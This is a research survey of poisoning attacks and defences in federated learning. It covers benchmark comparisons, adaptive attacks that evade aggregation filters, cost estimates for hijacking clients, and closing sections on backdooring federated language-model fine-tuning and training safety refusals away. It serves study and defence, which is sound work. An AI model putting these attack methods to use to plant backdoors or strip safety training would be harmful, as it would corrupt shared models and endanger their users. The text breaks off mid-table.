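| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 71.2% |
| Random noise | 66.5% | 50.3% |
| Sign flipping | 57.9% | 54.2% |
| Fang | 60.9% | 50.5% |
| A Little Is Enough | 57.6% | 70.1% |
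| Inner product manipulation | 56.4% | 65.5% |
| Min-Max | 60.3% | 65.7% |
| Min-Sum | 57.3% | 65.7% |
| Mimic | 93.7% | 65.5% |

Plain noise did the most damage on CIFAR-10 in FLPoison's averages, although it barely affected robust rules in the tests by Fang's group. The results are compatible because Fang's group used subtler noise and FLPoison's averages include defences that can't reliably reject extreme values. Noise poses little threat to a server that uses the median. The averages are therefore more useful to an attacker who doesn't know the server's defence than to an operator who does.

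A Little Is Enough lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by only about one percentage point but was among the most damaging attacks on MNIST. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak CIFAR-10 result to the formula that sets the size of the attack's shift, which gave too small a value on that dataset. An attacker could choose a larger value by hand.

The benchmark also supports the argument in *FedReview* that tests with one training step per round exaggerate some attacks. With one step, Min-Max lowered accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-10 from 63.0% to 49.9%. With several steps, accuracy under the same attack was 71.7%.

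The other seven attacks were meant to produce particular wrong answers. A fixed pixel pattern with no further refinement was the most successful, at about 74% on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the split-pattern attack DBA averaged 63%, model replacement 57%, Neurotoxin 26% and Bhagoji's alternating attack 5%. The more elaborate attacks have more settings to tune, and Zhang and colleagues used similar settings throughout. These success rates also don't measure how long backdoors last, which is Neurotoxin's main advantage.

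The next table compares the defences. The first two columns show accuracy averaged over the eight attacks on accuracy, where higher is better. The last two show attack success averaged over the seven targeted attacks, where lower is better.

| Defence | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
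| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Bulyan | 56.4% | 63.0% | 27.8% | 11.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Norm bounding | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| Centred clipping | 66.8% | 61.9% | 74.1% | 59.8% |
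| CRFL | 68.9% | 51.4% | 76.0% | 63.4% |
| Bucketing with Krum | 38.5% | 41.1% | 81.2% | 63.1% |

FLAME gave the most even protection against both kinds of attack. DnC, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed, finds the direction in which the updates differ most and discards those that lie furthest along it. It worked against both kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, but failed to stop more than half of the targeted attacks on MNIST. FLTrust worked well against both kinds on MNIST, but gave weak protection against backdoors on CIFAR-10.

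The other defences protected against at most one of the two kinds of attack. Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan blocked nearly all backdoors on CIFAR-10 but left the model less accurate on MNIST than plain averaging did. The median and norm bounding preserved some accuracy but were much less effective against backdoors. The trimmed mean, centred clipping and CRFL performed about as well as plain averaging against backdoors, and CRFL's noise made the model less accurate on CIFAR-10 than it was with no defence.

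FLTrust's 46% is far above the results in the original study, where no backdoor succeeded more than 3% of the time. Cao and colleagues tested only one kind of backdoor, with updates scaled up a hundredfold in most tests and one training step per round. An attacker who mixes backdoor examples with plenty of ordinary ones and doesn't scale the result will send an update that points largely in the right direction, so FLTrust would give it a high trust score.

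Krum's low figures for backdoors may be too optimistic, because the benchmark used standard versions of the attacks. Bhagoji's and Wang's groups got past Krum by tuning their attacks.

The bucketing result looks like a poor test of the method. A bucket of two clients contains at least one attacker 36% of the time if 10 of 50 clients are malicious, and 73% of the time if 24 are, so bucketing should struggle when there are many attackers. But bucketing also reached only 48% accuracy on MNIST under the targeted attacks, compared with 90% for plain averaging. The settings or the implementation were probably also at fault, since Karimireddy and colleagues reached 93% with Krum and bucketing on non-IID digits when there was no attack.

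Non-IID data weakened almost everything. With one training step per round on MNIST, FLAME kept 94.4% accuracy under the attacks on IID data but only 55.0% on non-IID data, while FLTrust fell from 95.4% to 88.3%. For targeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues combined accuracy and attack success into one score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without attack}} + 1 - \text{attack success rate}$$

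A perfect defence scores 2. The best defences reached about 1.8 on IID data and 1.6 on non-IID data. If a defence preserved all of the model's accuracy, a score of 1.6 would mean that 40% of attacks succeeded.

A separate test on MNIST varied the number of malicious clients from 5 to 24 out of 50. Accuracy under attack fell by about 35% with Krum and 20% with FLAME, but by only about 1% with FLTrust and DnC. FLAME remained the best of the four against targeted attacks. Running time may also influence an operator's choice, because DnC took 735 times as long as plain averaging, while FLTrust and FLAME were much faster than DnC. Plain averaging is so fast that DnC's running time may still be acceptable for a small model.

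### New signals and attackers who know the rule

Recent defences look for signs of attack other than the distance and direction of an update. *Towards Attack-tolerant Federated Learning via Critical Parameter Analysis* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2023) scores each parameter's importance to a client by multiplying its value by its change in training. The paper found that honest clients largely share the same most and least important parameters, even with non-IID data, while poisoning changes both ends of the ranking. Its defence, FedCPA, gives less weight to clients with unusual rankings. FedCPA cut backdoor success from 51.4% to 21.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.6% to 43.2% on TinyImageNet, a larger set of photographs.

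The attacks on accuracy in that study were label flipping and random noise, which are easier to detect than Min-Max or A Little Is Enough. Honest clients differ most on parameters of medium importance, so an attacker who knew the rule could try to change only those.

Shome and Eiers's 2026 defence, CRAFT, uses compression to find malicious updates. The server compresses and decompresses each update, then records how it has changed in a "footprint" of five numbers, including the average error and the reduction in file size. Honest updates should produce similar footprints, so the server gives less weight to clients whose footprints are far from the main group and then takes a weighted median. CRAFT had the highest accuracy in 7 of 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the other 11.

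So far, CRAFT is a defence only against accuracy loss on IID data, because Shome and Eiers excluded backdoors and assumed that honest footprints form a compact group. The 18 combinations used six standard attacks. An attacker who knew the compressor's settings could compute an update's footprint before sending it and adjust the update until the footprint looked ordinary.

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a defence against attackers who behave honestly in some rounds to gain trust. It assumes that at least two clients are known to be honest. The server reduces each update to two numbers that capture the largest differences between clients. It then clusters the updates, using the distance between the known honest clients to decide how close together the members of a cluster should be. Some honest clients with rare data will fall outside the main cluster, so a small generator network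 creates artificial points around the cluster's edge and the server clusters everything again. If the artificial points connect an isolated client to the main cluster, the server treats that client's update as honest.

A server can realistically know two honest clients in a hospital network, but this is harder in a phone network where it doesn't address clients individually. The EnCAgg threat model also assumes that attackers don't know the aggregation rule, which excludes the adaptive attacks that Cao's group tried on FLTrust, such as placing malicious updates just close enough to the honest cluster to join it.

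Another 2026 paper, *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* by Zhao, Shi and colleagues, describes a similar attack. They argue that every defence has a boundary between updates it accepts and updates it rejects or reduces, and that attackers can do harm without crossing it. Their attack, BAPerturb, uses the previous global update as an estimate of the centre. It looks for an update within a set angle of the centre but at least a set distance from it, then changes some signs. Over many rounds, these acceptable updates move the model away from its proper course. Zhao and colleagues tested the attack against 13 aggregation rules, including FLAME and FLDetector, and concluded that it remains a significant threat despite them.

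### Checking updates that the server can't see

Krum, the median, FLTrust, FLAME and FLDetector all need individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. An operator who wants both privacy and filtering has three main options.

The simplest way to combine secure aggregation with robust filtering is to apply secure aggregation within groups. The server sees only each group's total and applies a robust rule to the totals, much as in bucketing. Larger groups give clients more privacy but make filtering harder. If 1% of clients are malicious and groups of 100 are chosen at random, about 63% of the group totals will include an update from at least one malicious client.

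A cryptographic proof can instead show that a hidden update obeys a limit. RoFL, which researchers at ETH Zurich introduced in 2021, adds such proofs to secure aggregation. Each client first publishes a commitment to its value $x_i$, which works like a sealed envelope. A common form is

$$C_i = g^{x_i} h^{r_i}$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public numbers, $r_i$ is a secret random number, and the arithmetic wraps around at a very large number. Nobody can read $x_i$ from $C_i$, and the client can't change $x_i$ later. Multiplying the commitments adds the hidden values:

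$$\prod_i C_i = g^{\sum_i x_i} h^{\sum_i r_i}$$

The server can therefore check that the total from secure aggregation matches the values clients committed to. Each client also sends a zero-knowledge proof that $x_i$ lies within the permitted range, without revealing anything else about it. To limit the length of a whole update, the client proves that the squares of its hidden values add up to at most $M^2$.

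In the earlier secure aggregation example, three clients held 12, 30 and 25. With a limit of 40, a malicious third client could no longer enter 50, because it couldn't produce a valid proof. It could still enter 40 and raise the total from 67 to 82. RoFL enforces norm bounding under encryption, so it has the same weaknesses as norm bounding, including vulnerability to edge-case backdoors.

These proofs take considerable computation because the amount grows with the number of parameters. ACORN, from 2023, reduced it. EIFFeL, from 2022, extended the idea to any check that the server can state publicly and apply to one update at a time. For example, the server could check that each update points in roughly the same direction as the server's own update, as in FLTrust. Rules such as Krum are harder to support because they compare clients' updates with one another.

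The third option is secure multi-party computation, in which several servers calculate a result together without any of them seeing the inputs. A client with the value 25 might send 71 to one server and 54 to another. These add up to 25 if the arithmetic wraps around at 100, but each looks random on its own. Nguyen and colleagues designed a version of FLAME that works this way, including its comparisons between clients. The inputs stay private only if the servers don't share what they receive, and the calculation is much slower than on ordinary numbers.

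### Attacks under cover of privacy noise

Noise affects poisoning differently depending on who adds it. When the server adds noise to the combined update, it can weaken a backdoor, as in the experiments of Sun's group. In local differential privacy, each client limits the length of its own update and adds noise before sending it:

$$\tilde{\Delta}_i = \text{clip}(\Delta_i, M) + \text{noise}$$

This protects clients even from the server, but it also makes honest updates differ more and gives an attacker more room to hide.

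Suppose honest values for a parameter have a standard deviation of 1, and each client adds noise with a standard deviation of 3. The combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2} = 3.16$. In the earlier 50-client example, A Little Is Enough shifted the median by 0.34 standard deviations, so the noise increases the shift from 0.34 to 1.07. The honest clients' noise tends to cancel out, but the malicious clients all push the same way. They don't have to add any noise, and the server can't tell whether they have.

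Some systems also mix data between clients to protect privacy, which gives an attacker another way to influence training. In *Turning Privacy-preserving Mechanisms against Federated Learning*, Arazzi, Nocera and colleagues (2023) attacked a recommender system that used local differential privacy and had each client train on artificial items derived from its neighbours' data. These items make it harder to tell which preferences belong to which user, but they also let a malicious client pass false information to its neighbours, who train on it honestly and include its effects in their own updates. A defence that checks for clients that differ from their community is then less likely to detect the attacker, because part of the community behaves the same way.

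Arazzi and colleagues tailored the attack to this system, so its success depended on the sharing between neighbours as well as on the noise. They tested it on three recommendation datasets. One version made the system's predictions about 60% worse on average. The other planted a fully effective backdoor in about 93% of cases, even when the server used recent defences.

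## How likely is poisoning to succeed against systems in use?

An attack on accuracy is unlikely to succeed against a very large network of phones whose server limits the length of updates. Servers that take a plain average of updates are more exposed, and so are small groups of organisations. Backdoors are harder to rule out in any of these systems, because an attacker may need only a few updates to plant one. These judgements rest on simulations and estimates of attackers' resources, not records of real attacks.

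### The cost of controlling clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued that researchers had exaggerated the danger of poisoning. Leading attack papers assumed that up to 25% of clients were malicious, and defence papers assumed up to 50%. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to reach 25%. They put the realistic maximum at 0.01% of clients for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning, which is easier to set up.

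An attacker could gain control of clients by buying phones for about $25 each and unlocking their operating systems, renting access to phones that criminals have already hijacked, or compromising a popular app and using it to exploit unpatched security holes. They would have to evade malware scanners and Android's checks for tampered devices, and might have to pay engineers to update the malicious code whenever the app changed. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that anyone who could do all this could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the company that makes the app might reach more than 10% of clients, but could probably take over the server as well.

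These costs make large shares implausible, but they don't imply the specific figure of 0.01%. That figure comes from an earlier survey and discussions among specialists, so it is an expert judgement rather than a measurement. A fixed percentage also represents very different numbers of phones in systems of different sizes. The table uses the group's price of $25 per phone and leaves out the cost of engineers.

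| Clients in the system | 0.01% of clients | Cost of phones | 20% of clients | Cost of phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100,000 | $2.5 million | 200 million | $5 billion |
| 1 million | 100 | $2,500 | 200,000 | $5 million |
| 34,000 | 3 or 4 | $100 or less | 6,800 | $170,000 |

The 0.01% limit is reasonable for a system as large as Gboard, but in a system with a million clients, a rival company could buy 1% of them for $250,000.

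### Projected gradient ascent

To make their test demanding, Shejwalkar and colleagues designed a stronger attack on accuracy, called projected gradient ascent. The attacker

1. trains a copy of the global model in reverse, so that each step raises the loss on ordinary examples,
2. subtracts the global model from the result to get a malicious update,
3. rescales that update to the average length of the honest updates its own clients compute,
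4. simulates the server's aggregation rule with a range of multipliers and keeps the one that moves the server's result furthest from the honest mean.

Suppose a model has one parameter whose best value is 2.0, the loss is half the squared distance from that value, and the learning rate is 0.5. Starting from 2.3, an honest client moves to 2.15 and then 2.075, an update of −0.225. An attacker training in reverse moves to 2.45 and then 2.675, an update of +0.375, and shrinks it to +0.225 to match the size of the honest update. With one parameter, this is the same as flipping the sign of the honest update. With many parameters, reverse training can also find directions that raise the error faster than reversing the honest update would.

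In the last step, the attacker scales the update according to the server's rule. Under norm bounding, the group assumed that the attacker knew the limit and scaled the update to exactly that length. Plain averaging doesn't limit the update's size, so there the attacker multiplied it by a very large number such as $10^{20}$.

### Results with few malicious clients

The group used three datasets, with far more clients than most earlier studies and only a small sample selected in each round.

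| Dataset | Clients | Selected per round | Rounds | 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 34,000 | 50 | 500 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 5,000 | 25 | 500 | 0.5 |

On two of the three datasets, 0.01% of clients is less than one client. It is unclear how the simulation handled a tenth of a client, so the results on the third, FEMNIST, are the easiest to interpret.

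Unfortunately, those are also the results on which the paper contradicts itself. Its introduction gives these accuracies for plain averaging:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% malicious | Model poisoning, 0.01% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

By these figures, model poisoning lowers accuracy on FEMNIST by 10 percentage points and data poisoning lowers it by 2. But the results section gives losses of about 2 points for model poisoning and 5 for data poisoning, from a starting accuracy of 82.3%. The manuscript that Shejwalkar and colleagues prepared for the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy contains both sets of numbers.

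The group describes plain averaging as highly robust, but also writes that a fall in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% would be significant for a commercial service. By that standard, a loss of 9 or 10 points is a successful attack.

The results for norm bounding are much more convincing. At the realistic limits, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about 1 point on any of the three datasets. In most settings, it fell by less than 1 point even when 1% of clients were malicious. Another test ran for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients to see whether slow poisoning would add up. Accuracy fell by less than 5 points with norm bounding and did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean.

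A rough calculation shows why such a small share of attackers has little effect. Suppose the server selects 6,500 clients per round, as in the Gboard run described earlier, and limits each update to length $M$. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, an average of 0.65 take part in each round, and each can move the global model by at most $M/6{,}500$. Together they can move it by at most $0.0001M$ per round on average, or $0.3M$ over 3,000 rounds, even if honest training undoes none of it. Honest clients whose updates point in the same direction could move the model further than that in a single round.

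Norm bounding also requires very little computation. It measures each update once, while Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, or about 12.5 million pairs in a round of 5,000 clients. Norm bounding has a much higher overhead under secure aggregation, where the server needs cryptographic proofs to enforce the limit.

An even simpler remedy for data poisoning is to cap the number of examples each client trains on. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, data poisoning by 1% of clients had a negligible effect even when each malicious client trained on 1,000 times as much data as an honest one. The training program on the phone can enforce the cap because an attacker who only corrupts data doesn't control the program.

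### A best score can hide a collapse

Shejwalkar and colleagues measured damage by comparing the highest accuracy reached in any round without the attack with the highest reached in any round under it. If the attacked and unattacked models both peak at 82% in round 300, but the attacked one falls to 5% in round 301 and never recovers, the measured damage is zero.

This probably affects the results for plain averaging. The group writes that a single selected malicious client is enough to ruin the global model and prevent further learning. On FEMNIST, with 50 clients per round and 0.01% of them malicious, that should happen about once in 200 rounds. The chance of it happening at least once in 500 rounds is

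$$1 - 0.9999^{50 \times 500} \approx 92\%$$

Most runs should therefore end with a ruined model, but the score measures how well the model did before that happened. The group doesn't report this. It follows from the selection odds, and it would explain how such a destructive attack could appear so mild.

The measure makes sense for an operator who saves old versions of the model, tests each new one and goes back to the best. An update multiplied by $10^{20}$ is also easy to notice. But going back doesn't remove the attacker, who would return about 200 rounds later. A slower attack might never cause a drop sharp enough to make the operator go back, particularly if operators lack reliable benchmarks for what accuracy to expect, as the group itself argues.

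### Larger rounds select attackers more often

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness of plain averaging to random selection, because most rounds include no malicious client. If a share $p$ of a large population is malicious and the server selects $n$ clients, the chance that a round includes at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Malicious share | 50 clients per round | 5,000 clients per round |
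|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 99% |
| 1% | 39% | Almost 100% |

The group gives 5,000 as the upper end of round sizes in production but tested rounds of 25 to 50. With 5,000 clients per round, the first malicious client would appear after two or three rounds on average, long before the model had learned much. The group noticed that larger rounds make attacks on plain averaging stronger, so its reassuring result for plain averaging shouldn't be applied to the largest phone networks. The result for norm bounding is more likely to apply to them, because as rounds grow, each client's influence falls as fast as the number of malicious clients rises.

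A later test on a larger population appears to contradict this. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, treated 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow as clients and trained a language model on their posts for 1,500 rounds, selecting 50 clients per round. Fang's attack did serious damage when 20% of clients were malicious, which would mean hijacking more than 60,000 devices. Plain averaging was unaffected when the malicious share was small, though the paper gives the threshold as 5% in one sentence and 2% in the next.

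Random selection can't explain this result, since about 64% of rounds include a malicious client when 2% of clients are malicious. The choice of attack is a more likely reason. Fang's method produces updates that evade a filter, whereas an attacker facing a plain average would do better with one enormous update. The server also used Adam, which adjusts the size of each training step, so a huge average update doesn't move the model equally far. The test is good evidence that this attack fails in this system, but it doesn't show that plain averaging is safe in general.

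### Tests that favour defenders or attackers

*On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the experiments in 50 papers on defences and found that almost 40% tested only simple attacks such as random noise and label flipping. Close to half gave clients IID data, and many relied heavily on MNIST, whose digits are so easy to learn that almost any defence looks good on them. The trimmed mean, for example, looks effective on MNIST, where Fang's attack with 20% of clients malicious lowered accuracy only from 98.7% to 96.7%. The same attack lowered accuracy from 82% to 65% on FEMNIST and from 82% to 50% on CIFAR-10.

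An attack's measured effect also depends on how researchers divide the data among clients. Using pictures of clothing, Khan and colleagues compared the split that Fang's group had used, in which groups of clients hold similar data, with one in which every client has its own mix. At the most uneven settings, Fang's attack reduced the accuracy of a model trained with the trimmed mean to 75% under the first split and 59% under the second. Without an attack, the accuracies were 84% and 86%. A stronger attack by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr reduced accuracy under the second split to 51%.

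In about 40% of the papers, clients took only one training step per round. This also helps the attacker, because the model then needs many more rounds to learn and the attacker has more time. On MNIST, an earlier study reported that Fang's attack cut accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 such rounds. When Khan's group let clients take several steps per round, the model reached 98% accuracy in 50 rounds, and the attack cut that to 96%.

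Only 24% of the 50 papers tested a cross-device system. Some defences are therefore unproven on phones, and others, such as FLDetector and FedRecover, can't work there because they need a history of each client's updates. FedRecover did poorly even with clients that took part regularly. In one test, a model it repaired using 40 rounds' worth of fresh updates reached 76% accuracy, while a model retrained from scratch for 40 rounds reached 80%.

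### Backdoors under random selection

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only attacks on accuracy. They acknowledge that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, even though it fails to lower overall accuracy. Their conclusion that production systems are robust therefore doesn't extend to backdoors.

In March 2026, Chen and colleagues studied backdoors in a system whose server picked 10 of 100 clients at random each round and took a plain weighted average of their updates. Between 1% and 10% of clients were malicious. These clients didn't scale their updates and could share only their own past updates. Clients differed in their data, computing speed and network connection, so some trained for less time or failed to report back. The researchers compared these conditions with an idealised version in which clients were identical and always reliable.

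They also changed how to score an attack. Most papers report the attack success rate in the final round, which can be misleading if the rate jumps around. Chen and colleagues instead average it over the last tenth of training and report how much it varies. If $a_t$ is the success rate in round $t$ and $L$ is the set of the last $m$ rounds, the two measures are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{t \in L} a_t, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m} \sum_{t \in L} (a_t - \mu)^2}$$

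Suppose the success rate alternates between 20% and 100% over the last 200 rounds and ends on 100%. The usual score would be 100%, while the new measures would give an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 40 points. The group also calculates both figures for main-task accuracy, because a backdoor that visibly harms the model is unlikely to stay in use.

Under idealised conditions, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. Under the more realistic ones, results depended heavily on the data:

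| Data | Backdoors under realistic conditions |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Several attacks kept high success rates, though some fluctuated widely |
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | Success rates fluctuated widely |
| Texas100 (hospital records) | Edge-case backdoors worked consistently; DBA, Neurotoxin and unscaled replacement did much worse |
| Purchase100 (shopping records) | DBA did well at one malicious share, but main-task accuracy collapsed; unscaled replacement mostly failed |
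| IMDB and AG News (film reviews and news) | Several attacks succeeded, and the stronger ones did little harm to main-task accuracy |

The text results are the most worrying, because those backdoors worked and stayed hidden. The edge-case attack on hospital records is also a concern, because people often propose federated learning for hospitals.

Adding malicious clients sometimes weakened an attack. Chen and colleagues attribute this to random client selection and differences between clients. Chance may also play a part, since the same attacker can have very different opportunities from one run to the next.

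The study reports no results for attacks on accuracy, although its software includes ten of them. It also doesn't report settings such as the trigger pattern and the share of poisoned examples, some of which the researchers adjusted during the study, so a reader can't tell whether a weak result reflects realistic conditions or a poorly tuned attack.

The two research groups also mean different things by "realistic". Chen's share of malicious clients is 100 to 1,000 times larger than Shejwalkar's 0.01%. In Chen's image experiments, a single malicious client would take part in about 200 of the 2,000 rounds. In the Japanese Gboard run, the server made 19.5 million selections from 35.5 million available phones, so the average phone took part about 0.55 times. Chen's conditions are closer to a medium-sized system with regular participants than to a large phone network.

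### The odds of five rounds in a row

Chen and colleagues argue that long attacks are almost impossible under random selection. But the 0.001% chance that they give for an attack lasting five rounds is, as shown earlier, the chance that the server picks one particular client five times running. An attacker with several clients needs only one of them to be picked each time. With 5 malicious clients out of 100, the chance that a round of 10 includes at least one is

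$$1 - \binom{95}{10} \Big/ \binom{100}{10} \approx 41.6\%$$

The chance of this happening five rounds in a row is $0.416^5$, or about 1.2%, which is more than 1,000 times the published figure. With 10 malicious clients, it rises to about 13%.

These odds are only for five particular rounds, such as the next five. Over 2,000 rounds, an attacker with five clients is practically certain to have at least one selected in five consecutive rounds at some point, while an attacker with one client has a chance of about 1.8%. Few attackers need consecutive rounds anyway. With five clients, the attacker would take part in about 830 of the 2,000 rounds. The Anticipate attack described earlier planted lasting backdoors in models that classify photographs with 100 attacks at random times.

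Chen and colleagues are more convincing about attacks that need several malicious clients in the same round. They calculate that an attacker would have to control 71 of the 100 clients to be 99% certain of having at least four among the 10 selected. That is a serious obstacle to splitting a trigger among several clients, but it doesn't affect an attack that one client can carry out alone.

### Fake accounts and hijacked apps

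The cost estimates assume that an attacker has to buy or break into real phones. Fake clients running on emulators would be much cheaper. Shejwalkar and colleagues don't consider this possibility because they assume that production systems already keep fake clients out. They argue that a company facing millions of fake accounts should improve its device checks before deploying federated learning.

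That is sensible advice, but it limits their conclusion to systems with good device checks. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025), the paper on PoisonedFL, assumes one fake client for every five genuine ones, and the operator of a large phone network might well notice that many. But in a system with a million phones, 100 fake clients would reach Shejwalkar's 0.01%, and the operator of an app that lets anyone enrol without checking the device would have trouble spotting them.

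An attacker could gain control of thousands of real phones at once through a popular app or a software component that many apps share. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention this route but expect the attacker to use the phones for theft. Their reasoning applies best to criminals who want money quickly. Someone who wanted a widely used keyboard to suggest a political slogan or a company's name would have a reason to attack the model itself.

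Such an attacker wouldn't need many phones if the server didn't limit the length of updates. With 100 phones in a system like the Japanese Gboard run, they could expect the server to select one of them about 55 times. One selection might be enough, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor with one update from one client. In a system of this size, the limit on update length protects the model far more than random selection does.

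### Small groups of organisations

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical in cross-silo systems, even though every client takes part in every round and an attacker doesn't have to wait to be selected. The clients, such as banks and hospitals, sign contracts, employ professionals to maintain their software and risk prosecution if they cheat. An outsider would have to break in and remain undetected for a long time, which the researchers consider much harder than stealing data and leaving.

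They didn't test this argument with an experiment. A contract may deter a member from cheating, but it won't stop an outsider who has stolen an administrator's password. Attackers also need long-term access mainly when they want to lower accuracy, since they have to keep working against honest training. An intruder who wants to plant a backdoor may need access for only one round, preferably late in training.

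The group tested data poisoning in a cross-silo system and found a negligible effect, even with plain averaging. It simulated 50 organisations and assumed that a small share of their customers or patients supplied false data. When all the false data went to a few organisations, the many honest ones diluted its effect. The dilution would be far weaker in the four-member Cancer AI Alliance, where each organisation is 25% of the clients instead of 2%.

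Khan and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the reassuring study, agree that the cost of an attack protects the very largest systems, such as Gboard and Apple's Siri. But they expect many small and medium-sized systems to use freely available software, and write that attackers can poison these effectively, for example by tampering with network traffic between clients and the server. Standard encryption should prevent such tampering if the operator sets it up properly, so a small system's safety may depend more on ordinary computer security than on its aggregation rule.

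### Protections in current software

The software that operators use offers few protections against poisoning by default. Chen and colleagues compiled a table of 14 platforms, nine from industry and five from universities and research groups. Only three list an aggregation rule designed to resist malicious clients:

- IBM's platform offers Krum.
- Alibaba's FederatedScope offers Krum, Bulyan and others.
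- Flower, which Chen's table classes as academic, offers Krum and Bulyan.

Twelve of the 14 support differential privacy, which can help if the server itself limits the length of each update. Seven support secure aggregation.

The table lists what each platform supports, but a particular hospital or company may leave Krum off or write a better rule of its own. There are good reasons to leave Krum off. In a comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues with 1,000 clients and non-IID photographs, Krum reached only 46.9% accuracy without any attack, compared with 86.6% for plain averaging. Multi-Krum reached 86.2%, and norm bounding matched plain averaging. An operator who wants protection with little loss of accuracy would therefore do better to start with norm bounding than with Krum, the rule these platforms most often list.

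Google's redesigned system for Gboard provides stronger protection, but an operator whose clients still do the training would have to change its whole system to adopt the design.

Official guidance now treats these attacks as part of ordinary AI security. The main US document is *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. According to NIST, it covers poisoning, privacy and other attacks across the main ways of training a model, including federated learning, and discusses the limitations of some existing defences. Its common vocabulary should help operators compare claims.

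Chen and colleagues advise operators to test attacks under the system's own conditions, including its real number of clients and its rules for selecting them, before adopting an elaborate defence. They also suggest watching for unusual swings in accuracy during training, which accompanied many of the attacks in their experiments. Such monitoring would miss the stronger backdoors on film reviews and news, because these did little harm to main-task accuracy.

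### Evidence from real attacks

Neither Shejwalkar and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues describe a poisoning attack on a deployed federated system. They estimate what is realistic from device prices, the odds of a client being selected, and simulations. A record of real attacks would show how many clients attackers manage to control and whether they care more about lowering accuracy or planting backdoors.

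Such a record would be hard to compile because operators have trouble noticing either kind of attack. Even when someone uses a backdoor, the wrong answer may look like an ordinary mistake. If the server uses secure aggregation, operators also have no individual updates to examine later.

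## Can language models trained by many parties be poisoned in this way?

A few malicious clients can undo much of a language model's safety training and plant backdoors in it. The published tests mostly involve about ten clients, with a fifth or more of them malicious, so they are more relevant to a few organisations training a model together than to a large network of phones.

### Sending adapters instead of whole models

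Clients that train a language model together usually start from one that a company has already trained on a vast amount of text. They then fine-tune it by training it further on their own examples. In instruction tuning, each example pairs a request with a good answer.

A model with 7 billion parameters would make every update enormous, so most federated systems use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a change that is the product of two thin matrices:

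$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as $W_0$. Each client trains only $A$ and $B$, which form an adapter, and sends them to the server. The server averages the adapters much as it would average ordinary updates.

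Clients send $A$ and $B$ separately, which opens a new gap in the server's checks. In *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that the server never checks the product of the two matrices, though only the product changes the model. Suppose each matrix is a single number and honest clients send either (1, −1) or (−1, 1), so every product is −1. A malicious client can send (1, 1), where each number looks ordinary but the product is +1. They built an attack on this principle that needs no training data and no contact between malicious clients. They report that it worked on LLaMA, ChatGLM and GPT-2 models and that standard anomaly detectors missed it.

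An attack on an image classifier makes it choose the wrong label from a fixed list, but a language model can answer a request in countless ways, and an attacker may want it to explain how to commit a crime when it would normally refuse. To measure this harm, researchers send the model harmful requests and have a program or a second model decide whether each answer is safe.

### Training a model not to refuse

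In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with ten clients, three of them malicious. The server picked three clients in each of 100 rounds, and each client had 500 examples. Honest clients trained on real conversations from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. Malicious clients trained on harmful requests paired with answers that complied. The attackers took these pairs from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, or generated them with another language model. They didn't alter the resulting updates, so this was data poisoning.

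The table shows the share of safe answers to AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. One measure is based on matching fixed phrases, and the other uses MD-Judge, a language model that classifies answers. Helpfulness is scored out of 10 on ordinary requests.

| Honest data | Malicious data | Safe, set phrases | Safe, MD-Judge | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
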